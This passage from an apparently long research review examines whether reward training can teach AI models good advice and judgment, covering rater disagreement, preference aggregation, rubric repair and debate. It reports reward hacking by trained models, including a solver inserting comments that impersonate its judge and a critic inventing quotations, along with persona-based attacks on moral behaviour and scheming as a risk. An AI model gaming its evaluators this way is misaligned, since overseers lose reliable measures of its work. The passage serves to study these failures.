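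Developers could probably reduce some of the disagreement by telling raters more about the patient. The odds that raters disagreed were 2.55 times as high for prompts that lacked context or were ambiguously worded as for prompts without uncertainty. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. However, missing information explained only about 3% of the variation.

The cause of disagreement was easier to find in a study of the Thai bar examination, where the official grading rules were silent on one question. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three examiners grade the same 15 answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the examiners' agreement was 0.75 for the ten answers where the rules settled the matter, but −0.34 for the five answers to that question.

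Three examiners disagreed about answers that reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. Two scored these answers between 6 and 8 out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2. Five answers is a tiny sample, but the disagreement came from a gap in the rules, which allowed both readings.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues also had 26 language models score the answers. Twenty-two scored the disputed answers in or near the majority's range, and none reproduced the strict examiner's reading. A developer who picks the LLM judge that best matches a panel's average will therefore tend to pick one with the majority's view. The reward then looks consistent because it omits the minority view.

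The psychiatrists' disagreement was also stable. One of them gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 out of 5 for how clearly they stated the limits of AI. When a particular colleague gave a reply a 4 here, this psychiatrist gave it a 2 in 96% of cases. Interviews showed that one psychiatrist asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, another asked whether it would lead the person to seek help, and the third put cultural context first. Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging such scores produces midpoints that match no expert's judgment.

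Part of this gap matters less for training than it seems to. If one rater scores every reply two points lower than a colleague does, both still rank the replies in the same order, and training depends mainly on that ranking. Differences in raters' values cause trouble when they lead raters to rank the replies differently.

A larger panel could also hide the disagreement. Across all eight qualities, a single psychiatrist's reliability was 0.27, and the average of the three reached 0.53. By the formula used for the law professors, the average of 50 similar psychiatrists would reach about 0.95. That average would look almost as reliable as the professors' but would still combine incompatible ideas of good care.

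### Three raters and a bland answer

In the following example, three raters score four replies to the woman on a scale from 0 to 10. One rater prizes autonomy, one duty and one prudence.

| Main message of the reply | Autonomy | Duty | Prudence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do what you want with your own life | 9 | 2 | 4 | 5.0 |
| Go and care for your father | 2 | 9 | 4 | 5.0 |
| Keep the job and ask for unpaid leave | 4 | 3 | 9 | 5.3 |
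| There is a lot to weigh, so talk to your family | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |

The bland reply has the highest average, but it is nobody's first choice. All three raters put it second.

The bland reply may still be a fair compromise. If a developer had to send one reply to people with all three outlooks, each frank reply would get a 2 or a 3 from someone, while the bland one would get a 6 from everyone. A model that first asked the woman what mattered most to her could do better, since each outlook has a reply worth 9. The three-point gap comes from giving everyone the same answer and isn't evidence that the scores are wrong.

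Whether the bland reply won because of a Goodhart effect depends on why the raters gave it 6s. If each rater thinks the reply would be fairly helpful to someone who shares the rater's outlook, the average is a genuine compromise. If they gave it a 6 because they found nothing to object to, it may not help the woman at all, and all three scores overstate its value.

Training could make this worse. A sentence might gain one point from each of two raters and lose three from the third. Removing it would raise the average score by a third of a point. This is a reasonable trade if the points measure help and harm, but not if they measure annoyance. After enough such removals, the reply would draw no objections but be useless to everyone. A developer could check for this by asking people of each outlook whether the replies helped them decide. If people in all three groups reported less help while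 the scores rose, that would be a Goodhart effect.

### How preference training counts votes

RLHF usually collects comparisons between replies instead of scores. The reward model gives each reply $a$ a number $\hat u(a)$ and predicts that a rater will prefer $a$ to $b$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{\hat u(a)}}{e^{\hat u(a)}+e^{\hat u(b)}}.$$

This assumes that one set of numbers lies behind everyone's choices. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, asked what happens when choices also depend on hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model can't see. A rater's values are an example. They prove that the reward model then ranks replies by their Borda count, named after a well-known voting rule:

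$$\mathrm{BC}(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal A}p(a,b).$$

Here $\mathcal A$ is the set of possible replies and $p(a,b)$ is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers $a$ to $b$. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can assign any number to any reply. Real reward models meet these conditions only approximately.

With four replies, the Borda count gives 3 points to each rater's favorite, 2 to the next, then 1 and 0, and tied replies split their points equally. The bland reply gets 2 points from each rater, or 6 in total. The advice to keep the job gets 5, and the other two replies get 3.5 each. In this case the Borda count and the average score pick the same winner.

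If the bland reply were worse, so that every rater gave it 4.5 instead of 6, its average would be the lowest of the four. But it would still be everyone's second choice, so its Borda count would remain 6 and preference training would still rank it first. Comparisons record which reply a rater prefers but not by how much, so a reply can win by being slightly better than the replies each rater dislikes.

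*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the Borda count as favoring consensus candidates and smoothing over sharp disagreement. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures the loss in utility as the best achievable average utility divided by the average that training delivers. In the example with the worse bland reply, that ratio is 5.33/4.5, or about 1.19. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that RLHF follows the majority on each pair if one person labels each comparison. Following the majority wouldn't change the winner here, because two of the three raters prefer the bland reply to each frank one.

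Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda count ranks replies by their average value if the differences between raters act like independent random noise with the same distribution for every reply. Differences in raters' values often fail this condition because they concentrate on particular replies.

Their example of such a failure is a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly wealthy high school students. Few of them want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users are wealthy and lose 1 point of usefulness when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20% gain 20 points. Mentioning it adds 3.2 points on average, but 80% of comparisons go against it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, however many there are.

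Raters may also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the prudence rater falsely ranks the bland reply last, that reply's Borda count falls to 4. The advice to keep the job, which is this rater's first choice, then wins with 5, against 4.5 for each of the other two replies.

Siththaranjan and colleagues found signs of hidden context in a real dataset in which raters had compared some pairs of replies for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model produce harmful content. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons scored the harmful reply above the safe one 52.4% of the time, and one trained only on the harmlessness comparisons did so 3.7% of the time. Training on both gave 25.1%, though neither group of raters had been asked to balance helpfulness against harmlessness.

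### Drift without an agreed target

If raters disagree about what good advice is, it isn't obvious what a proxy for it could drift away from.

One answer is to measure drift against each standard separately. Suppose training raises quick ratings of the replies, but the scores the three raters give after careful reading fall from (6, 6, 6) to (4, 4, 4). The replies have become worse by every standard, so we don't need to decide which standard is right. If the careful scores instead go from (6, 6, 6) to (8, 3, 6), the replies have become better by the standard of autonomy and worse by the standard of duty, and there may be no single answer to whether they improved overall.

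German examination law takes a similar approach. Nagl explains that examiners may set their own standards but must apply them equally to every script, and may not mark a defensible, consistently argued solution as wrong. An examiner can break these rules even if nobody agrees on the best solution. Nagl found no study testing whether automatic graders give credit for defensible alternatives, so an LLM judge might well penalize them without anyone noticing.

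Another answer is that the target is what raters would endorse on reflection, after more thought and a fair hearing of objections. This explains why the Claude users who regretted sending messages it had drafted could call their earlier approval a mistake. But raters may still disagree after reflection. The psychiatrists had discussed practice ratings before they started, and in interviews afterward each gave coherent reasons for a different approach. Nobody can observe a rater's fully considered view either, so a developer would need another proxy for it. A persuasive model could also influence the rater's reflection.

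A more skeptical answer is that the comparison with mathematics fails. If there is no target for good judgment, a proxy can't drift from it, so it makes no sense to say that the drift is larger for advice than for arithmetic. Training on one panel's values may still be unfair to people who don't share them, but that unfairness is about whose values count rather than measurement error.

The skeptical answer is plausible for whatever disagreement remains once raters have the same facts and have thought carefully. But it answers only part of the woman's question, because some mistakes, such as misstating a pension rule, make a reply worse by all three standards. For such mistakes, measuring drift against each standard is the most practical approach, since researchers can do it without knowing what people would conclude on reflection.

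Disagreement also makes drift harder to detect, even when replies have become worse by every standard. With too few ratings, a developer can mistake a real decline for a difference in taste. If ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5, the developer needs about 16 ratings before training and 16 after to detect a fall of half a point, with the same significance and power as in the earlier calculations. If the standard deviation is 2, the developer needs about 250 each time.

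### Rewarding good arguments

Developers who lack an agreed standard for good judgment can instead measure something that often accompanies it, such as agreement with the majority, a well-constructed argument or consistency. One test of consistency swaps the order of the options. If a model tells a woman to resign when that option comes first, and to stay when staying comes first, it isn't responding to her situation. But a model that told everyone to resign would pass the test even though it ignored their situations.

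In October 2026, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported an experiment on whether rewarding good moral arguments improves moral judgment. They took 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and used a logic program to check that no action could fulfill both conflicting duties in each. A small Gemma model, with 4.5 billion effective parameters, argued each dilemma from five ethical standpoints, including Kant's ethics and utilitarianism. It wrote eight answers to each prompt, then compared every pair for argument quality in both orders. Answers that won more comparisons earned a higher reward, which did not depend on an answer key.

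When the model compared pairs of arguments that people had already rated, it gave no clear verdict on a third of them. On the rest, it preferred the same argument as people 78.5% of the time.

Training made the model's own arguments more forceful. It used "must" and "should" more often and "because" and "though" less often, and its answers grew from 780 to 1,078 words despite a penalty for length. The style changed in much the same way whichever ethical standpoint the model argued from. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues then tested the model on other moral questions.

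| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap order | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Reply to a request for advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with the narrator, whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more consistent and more direct, but it sided with the narrator about as often as before, accepted users' framing more often and did worse on the fables. A developer who tracked only consistency and directness would have thought its judgment had improved. The problem is visible without choosing between the five ethical standpoints, since none of them justifies siding with whoever tells the story.

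De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts uses the easiest premise available, which is the one in the user's question. If the woman wrote, "My brother will never help, so I have to resign, don't I?", such a model might firmly agree without asking about her brother. The researchers haven't tested this explanation directly, but they made the original model even more consistent without training, by putting four chosen examples in the prompt. It then changed its verdict only 2.1% of the time but accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of cases.

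The losses in the main experiment were modest. Fable accuracy fell by 3.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 4.8. The framing figures are based on scores the model gave its own replies. When a larger Gemma model scored the same replies, its scores showed a rise of 4.3 points, but the two models' scores for individual replies agreed only weakly, and nobody checked either set against human ratings.

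The researchers trained only one small model, and each version of it only once. Consistency and accuracy diverged in two versions, one trained on invented dilemmas and one with the reward applied to the model's reasoning as well as its answers. In every version the model judged itself, so a separate judge might have produced a different result. No people rated the trained model's arguments.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues take no position on which ethical framework is correct, and the fable test accepts only one moral per fable. The results therefore show that the model did worse by the standards of particular tests, but not that it moved away from moral truth. The experiment also had no mathematical counterpart, so it can't show that the same training would have harmed a verifiable skill less.

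### Moral rewards under attack

*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (Singh, September 2026) gives more favorable evidence about moral rewards. Singh trained an open model with 27 billion parameters on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do well by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. The reward combined the game's payoff with Claude Sonnet 4.6's score for the model's moral reasoning. In a quarter of training episodes, the prompt also told the model to adopt a persona that might override its moral principles.

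Singh then gave the model 205 moral scenarios, each with four possible actions. Each action was annotated with scores for harm, deception and similar faults from 0 to 1, where lower is better. Persona attacks worsened the original model's score by 0.175 on average but the trained model's by only 0.030. Attacks still worsened the score by 0.168 for a model that had the same exposure to personas but received random rewards, so that exposure doesn't explain the improvement.

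The test scored the actions the model chose, so the improvement wasn't just a change in how it talked about morality. This counts against the idea that rewarding moral reasoning can teach only moral language. But when the prompt told the trained model to be Lord Varys, a schemer from *Game of Thrones*, its score worsened from 0.045 to 0.167.

Accuracy on a separate set of 200 yes-or-no moral questions also fell, from 78% to about 67%. In related runs that trained without personas, accuracy fell by about as much in the same model but not in two smaller models, so moral rewards don't always reduce accuracy.

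Nobody checked Claude's scores against human moral judgments, and a single research group annotated the scenarios. Singh also ran no control in which Claude rewarded a quality unrelated to morality, so the model's scores may have risen partly because it picked up Claude's general habits. The loss of accuracy is easier to interpret because the yes-or-no questions had an answer key.

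## Training judgment with less exposure

Even if the same training pressure damages advice more than code, and less visibly, developers may still be able to train advice safely. They could apply less pressure, copy good advisers instead of maximizing a score, or improve the score. They could also give raters more help, or train on tasks they can check and rely on the skill carrying over to advice.

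### Applying less pressure

Damage depends on pressure as well as exposure. The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted for best-of-$n$ sampling makes this explicit if we write it in terms of KL divergence:

$$R = \alpha\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}} \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

The second term is the loss. It multiplies $\beta$, which measures exposure, by the amount of optimization. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 for both code and advice, but $\beta$ is 0.1 for code and 0.3 for advice.

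| | KL (nats) | Gain | Loss | Net improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, best of about 22,000 | 9 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Advice, best of about 22,000 | 9 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Advice, best of about 6 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The lightly optimized advice is three times as exposed as the heavily optimized code but loses only a third as much. It also improves less. The largest net improvement on the curve is $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$, which is 2.5 for code and 0.83 for advice. Light optimization can therefore prevent most of the damage, but only by giving up improvement that a better reward would have made possible.

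To get the most from restraint, a developer has to know when to stop training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that nobody can find the best stopping point without ground truth, and that training past it is harmful. A cautious developer can stop well before any plausible peak in performance, but this gives up still more improvement.

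Instead of stopping early, a developer can change what training favors. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose an alternative to the KL penalty, with the objective

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tilde R\right] \;-\; \gamma\,\lVert\nabla_\phi J\rVert^2.$$

Here $\tilde R$ is the proxy reward, $J$ is its average, and the gradient $\nabla_\phi J$ measures how quickly that average changes as the model's weights $\phi$ change. The constant $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty, which makes training favor policies whose average reward would barely change if the weights changed slightly.

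The reasoning is that answers with nearly the same meaning should be about equally good. If a judge gives one reply to the woman 1 point out of 5, but gives a nearly identical reply 5 points because it contains a few stray brackets, at least one score must be wrong. A policy that relies on the brackets sits on a narrow peak of reward, and the penalty steers training away from such peaks.

Ackermann and colleagues tested this on grade-school mathematics with two kinds of reward. One was a rule that compared the final answer with the answer key. The other was a 1.5-billion-parameter LLM judge, which saw the correct answer and scored each solution from 1 to 5. The table shows test accuracy for a policy that started at 37.5%.

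| Restraint | Trained on the rule | Trained on the judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 75.7% | 67.8% |

Restraint made little difference when the reward was accurate and a huge difference when the policy could exploit it. Restraint can also lower performance when the reward is accurate. For a smaller policy trained on the rule, the KL penalty reduced accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%. Developers therefore have reason to train advice with more restraint than arithmetic.

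But this judge had the answer key, so the experiment doesn't show how well restraint works without one. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the gradient penalty may favor a broad peak that is wrong. A bias that all raters share could easily produce one. If raters like reassurance however the model phrases it, small changes to a reassuring reply hardly affect its score, so the penalty does little to discourage reassurance.

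Their test on general requests can't rule this out, because GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the training preferences and judged the final replies. Any fault it overlooks would have been missed in both training and evaluation. In that test, the largest model beat reference replies 59.2% of the time with the gradient penalty, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 44.2% with neither.

Reducing optimization pressure doesn't change the four features of judgment that expose it to Goodhart effects. It only limits how much harm they do, and a developer can easily bring the pressure back when choosing which model to release. For example, a developer who trains 50 versions lightly and releases the one that users rate highest is still optimizing for approval.

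### Imitating good advisers

Leong proposes avoiding the score altogether by training models to imitate people the developer considers wise. The proposal appears in *An Overview of “Obvious” Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors*, another prize-winning entry in the competition on automating wisdom and philosophy. The developer would start with a model trained on internet text, train it further on serious discussions and then on the chosen people's writing and conversation, and finally make a separate version for each person.

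This kind of training makes the words a person actually used more probable. Suppose one of the chosen people is a retired nurse who has advised hundreds of families. The model learns to predict what she would write to the woman, and the training doesn't favor a more flattering answer.

Leong argues that "the nurse would say this" is a safer target than "this is wise". If the model misleads the developer about what the nurse would say, it probably does less harm than misleading them about what is wise. Imitation is also easier to check. The developer can hold back 100 of the nurse's replies and compare them with the model's, or ask her directly. She can answer extra questions where the model is most uncertain, resolve apparent contradictions and write out reasoning she normally skips. Someone who has died can't do any of this, however much they wrote.

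So imitation supplies a ground truth for how closely a model matches the nurse, but that doesn't establish that she is right, and a perfect copy of her would have her blind spots. Leong hopes to go beyond any one person by letting several imitations talk to each other, but someone then has to judge whether the result is better than what each would have said alone.

One objection is that choosing whom to imitate takes judgment. Leong replies that conventional training has the same problem, because the developer chooses the raters, and that the choice is easier to see when the people are named. Different users could also consult different advisers, and the first advisers could help identify people the developer overlooked.

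The reply is fair, but a developer with poor judgment may still choose poor advisers, much as Plato's examiner may choose an impostor. However, the developer chooses before training, so the policy can't influence the choice, and a faithful copy of a mediocre adviser is no worse than the original. Separate copies also avoid the bland compromise that comes from averaging raters with different values. These advantages disappear if the developer makes 1,000 copies and keeps the most popular one, because that amounts to best-of-1,000 sampling.

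Leong offers these assessments as "hot-takes" and reports no experiment. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith considers it an open question whether a model trained on a person's output, without access to their thoughts, would act like that person in unfamiliar situations. The nurse's letters, for example, may not mention what she noticed and decided to leave out. Imitation also doesn't solve the problem of late feedback, because if she never learned how the families fared, her letters can't provide that information to a model trained on them.

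### Repairing the score

Developers who keep using a score can look for its weaknesses before training begins. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this by repeatedly attacking a rubric and repairing it.

In each round, an attacker writes a bad reply meant to satisfy every criterion in the rubric. A verifier checks that the reply earns full marks, and a quality judge checks that its flaw is real and serious. A repair agent then revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the bad reply now loses marks and a reviewer agrees that the other valid criteria are intact. The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision.

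A rubric for the woman's question might include the criterion "mentions unpaid leave". An attacker could satisfy it by wrongly claiming that only new parents can take unpaid leave. The repair agent might then change the criterion to "states correctly who can take unpaid leave".

Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Rubrics from RubricArmor picked the better answer 77.1% of the time on average across nine test sets, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. The number of criteria hardly grew, so longer lists don't explain the improvement. When the attacker only described possible flaws instead of writing out bad replies, accuracy was 71.7%.

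Repaired rubrics gave higher accuracy than rubrics written in one attempt. The gain was 12 to 13 points on one benchmark's knowledge, reasoning and mathematics questions, about 4 points on two sets of conversations, and about 3 on two sets of coding questions. Repair therefore helped well beyond mathematics, but less on conversations, which are closer to advice. The researchers also trained three small policies with the rubrics. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons.

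The method can repair only the flaws that its quality judge recognizes, and Yang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's errors can end up in the rubric. In the main tests, one language model served as attacker, quality judge, repair agent and reviewer. If that model overlooks how hard it is to find work after years as a carer, it may never attack a rubric for omitting this, and as judge it would probably reject the attack if it did.

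Another method keeps the same rubric but makes it harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes some of the criteria at random at each training step. It scores all replies to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion then raises the score only when that criterion is kept.

They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical and science rubrics, and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored its replies on separate benchmarks. The table shows those scores as percentages. The late average covers steps 400 to 600.

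| Criteria removed at each step | Medical, peak | Medical, late average | Science, peak | Science, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout reduced the decline but didn't stop it. In science, scores fell 21.5 points from their peak without dropout and 16.4 points with dropout removing half the criteria. Training without dropout and stopping near the peak would have given a score of 67.5, about 10 points better than the late average with dropout. Stopping there requires using the stronger judge during training. Its tokens cost about 20 times as much as the training judge's, but a developer can afford to use it every 20 steps, as these researchers did.

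Random removal also works poorly when several criteria reward the same thing. If three criteria favor a tidy summary and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time. Removing similar criteria as a group raises this to 50%, and Yang, Guo and colleagues found that it further improved the stronger judge's scores. Removing criteria still doesn't make up for any that were missing from the start.

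Developers can also combine several judges, but this helps only with errors that the judges don't share. If a judge wrongly approves 30% of bad replies, and a third of those approvals involve a flaw that every judge misses, a hundred judges who must all agree would still pass 10% of bad replies. Further training would then favor replies with the flaws that every judge misses.

A better rubric can supply some of the missing ground truth by including facts that somebody knows, but it can't show what will happen to the woman's father. It also can't settle a dispute about values, because the quality judge must first decide which replies count as bad. A judge that puts duty first might classify "do what you want with your own life" as a successful attack on the rubric, while one that puts autonomy first might classify it as a good reply.

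### Helping the rater with debate

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on competition mathematics. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the validation problems itself, and the trained model soon surpassed it.

The same policy wrote a solution as the solver and argued as the critic that the solution was wrong. The judge then voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six votes favored the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy, not for training.

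Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined as the reward kept rising. With a critic, it peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

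The solver's behavior helps explain the difference. Without a critic, it learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions included such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the solver didn't develop these tricks, although it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

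But the critic can exploit the judge too. In early experiments it won almost every debate by writing very long criticisms. Kenton and colleagues prevented this with limits of up to 150 words, which also left less room to explain subtle errors. They expect that players trained through debate will end up exploiting the judge unless developers restrict them. When they weakened the judge, the critic began to invent quotations and accuse the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply made up for much of the judge's weakness.

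The critic was also supposed to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did, because its reward rose whenever the solver lost. This incentive could cause more trouble with advice, because every reply to the woman leaves something out and a critic can always find a complaint. If the judge accepts such complaints, the policy may learn to hedge every sentence.

A critic could still help a lot with the checkable parts of her question. The judge can look up an overlooked allowance for carers, but not whether the reply gives too little weight to her father's wishes. Kenton and colleagues say that persuasive but unsound arguments may be much harder to recognize in subjective domains. They call whether the benefits carry over to those domains the most important open question. Debate mainly addresses the problem of weak raters. It doesn't speed up feedback or produce agreement about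 values.

Dividing a hard evaluation into smaller ones can also help raters. One person could check the pension rules, another the medical claims and a third the tone. This works less well when nobody involved understands the whole. Carlsmith doubts that a huge team of average online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if they divided up the work and listened to AI systems debate it.

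Someone also has to combine the pieces, and the worry that Bowkis and colleagues raise about shared errors applies here too. If five checks favor resigning but all depend on the same guess that the brother won't help, they provide no more evidence than one check. A rater who sees five separate reports may not know this, and working it out takes the kind of judgment that dividing the question was supposed to make unnecessary.

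### Training on what can be checked

A developer could also train a model without rewarding its advice. It could instead train the model on mathematics, code and forecasts, where the checks are better, and rely on it to apply what it learns when it gives advice.

Carlsmith's plan for AI safety research also starts with checkable work, but doesn't rely only on transfer. He would first automate research that people can evaluate with experiments or formal methods. The automated researchers would then run huge numbers of experiments on ways of evaluating everything else. For example, they could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields can reach those results with help from the model and a method such as debate. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether the method helps people find them.

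Methods that pass such tests would help people evaluate conceptual research, which Carlsmith defines as work that people can assess only by thinking and arguing about it. He is cautiously optimistic that the plan can begin without major conceptual advances. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* accepts that making AI safe may take a lot of conceptual research, so the plan has to go beyond checkable work.

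The plan also includes studying how models generalize. If people can evaluate physics problems at the first two levels of difficulty but not the third, researchers can train a model on the first level and test it on the second. Success would be some evidence that the model will also do well on the third.

Critics object that this can't distinguish a model that has learned to give good answers from one that has learned to give answers people approve of. Suppose people correctly judge 99% of answers about pension rules, but only 60% of answers about how to weigh a father's comfort against a salary. The two models would have reason to differ on only about 10 of 1,000 pension answers, but could differ on 400 of 1,000 answers about the father. A test on pension rules would therefore barely separate the models, even though one would be a much worse adviser.

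They also argue that even ordinary science depends on conceptual insight. One critic found that published figures for how long the brain takes to reabsorb a neurotransmitter differ about tenfold. Repeating the experiments could confirm both figures, because one experiment probably measured how fast the neurotransmitter leaves the gap between cells rather than how fast it is reabsorbed. This isn't conceptual research on Carlsmith's definition, because an experiment can test the explanation once somebody suggests it. The critic answers that an experiment can confirm an insight a model offers, but can't confirm that the model has offered every insight that matters. The woman has the same difficulty when a reply leaves something out.

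Carlsmith himself raises another risk. Training on checkable tasks may improve judgment only once models are much more capable in general. By then they may also be more likely to scheme, meaning to work secretly against their developers to gain power.

Evidence on transfer within mathematics is mixed. Ackermann and colleagues trained a model on competition problems, using a rule to check its answers, and tracked its accuracy on easy and hard categories of test problems. In the hardest categories, accuracy rose from 11.7% at the start to 15.2% at step 250, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. In the easiest categories, it rose from 87.0% to 87.9% between steps 250 and 1,000. Accurate rewards for checkable answers therefore helped with harder problems, but further training kept helping only with a gradient penalty.

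Kenton and colleagues found that training on correct answers produced a much larger gap between reward on training problems and reward on new ones than training with a judge did. They don't yet know why. Forecasting is more hopeful, since Chandak and colleagues found that training a model on news questions also improved its probability estimates on other kinds of test.

None of these results shows whether training on mathematics and code makes advice better or worse. Researchers could test this directly by training a model only with verifiers and comparing its advice before and after. Specialists could check the factual parts of the advice, and researchers could test whether the model notices missing information and whether it changes its advice when the woman insists harder without giving new reasons. Even a good result wouldn't resolve disagreements about values, because skill at mathematics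 doesn't determine, for example, how much a daughter owes her father.

### How people learn judgment

People learn judgment under the same four conditions. Nobody gives them an answer key, they often don't find out how a choice turned out until years later, their teachers may judge no better than they do, and the people around them disagree about what matters. Some still become good advisers, so these conditions don't make good judgment impossible to learn.

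People learn under much less optimization pressure than models do. An adviser who sees 150 people a year for 40 years handles 6,000 cases. A training run that scores 256 replies at each of 600 steps scores about 154,000, and adjusts the model toward whatever scored well. An adviser who likes being thanked may slowly become more agreeable, but she doesn't try out thousands of phrases and keep those that get the most thanks.

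People also get feedback that includes reasons. A friend might tell an adviser, "You never asked what my father wanted." The adviser then knows to ask that question next time. A score of 3 out of 10 doesn't show what went wrong, and training on it makes every part of the reply less likely, including the parts that were right.

A third difference is that a person can care about something other than approval. An adviser who wants her friend's life to go well can discount thanks she earned by flattery. If they stay friends, she may also see what happened and remember what she advised. Reward training reinforces whatever earned the reward, whether or not the model has anything like a separate concern for the person it advises. The model may have acquired something like that concern from human writing, but the reward doesn't directly show whether it has.

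The human example is less reassuring about how well judgment turns out. Tetlock's political experts had long experience but forecast distant events no better than newspaper readers. People in power can also lose their judgment when everyone around them flatters them, which is close to the feared effect of training models on approval. People who learn well often have some protection against this, such as quick feedback on part of their work or colleagues willing to disagree.

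Developers can copy some of these protections. They can train on written criticism as well as scores, ask users months later how things went, and use fewer rounds of reward training. They also have a starting point, because language models are trained on a great deal of human advice, much of it with reasons. But a person who gives bad advice at 30 can use the lesson at 50, whereas a model will probably be out of use before its developer learns how the woman's decision turned out. The developer would have to record the advice and use what it learns to train a later model.
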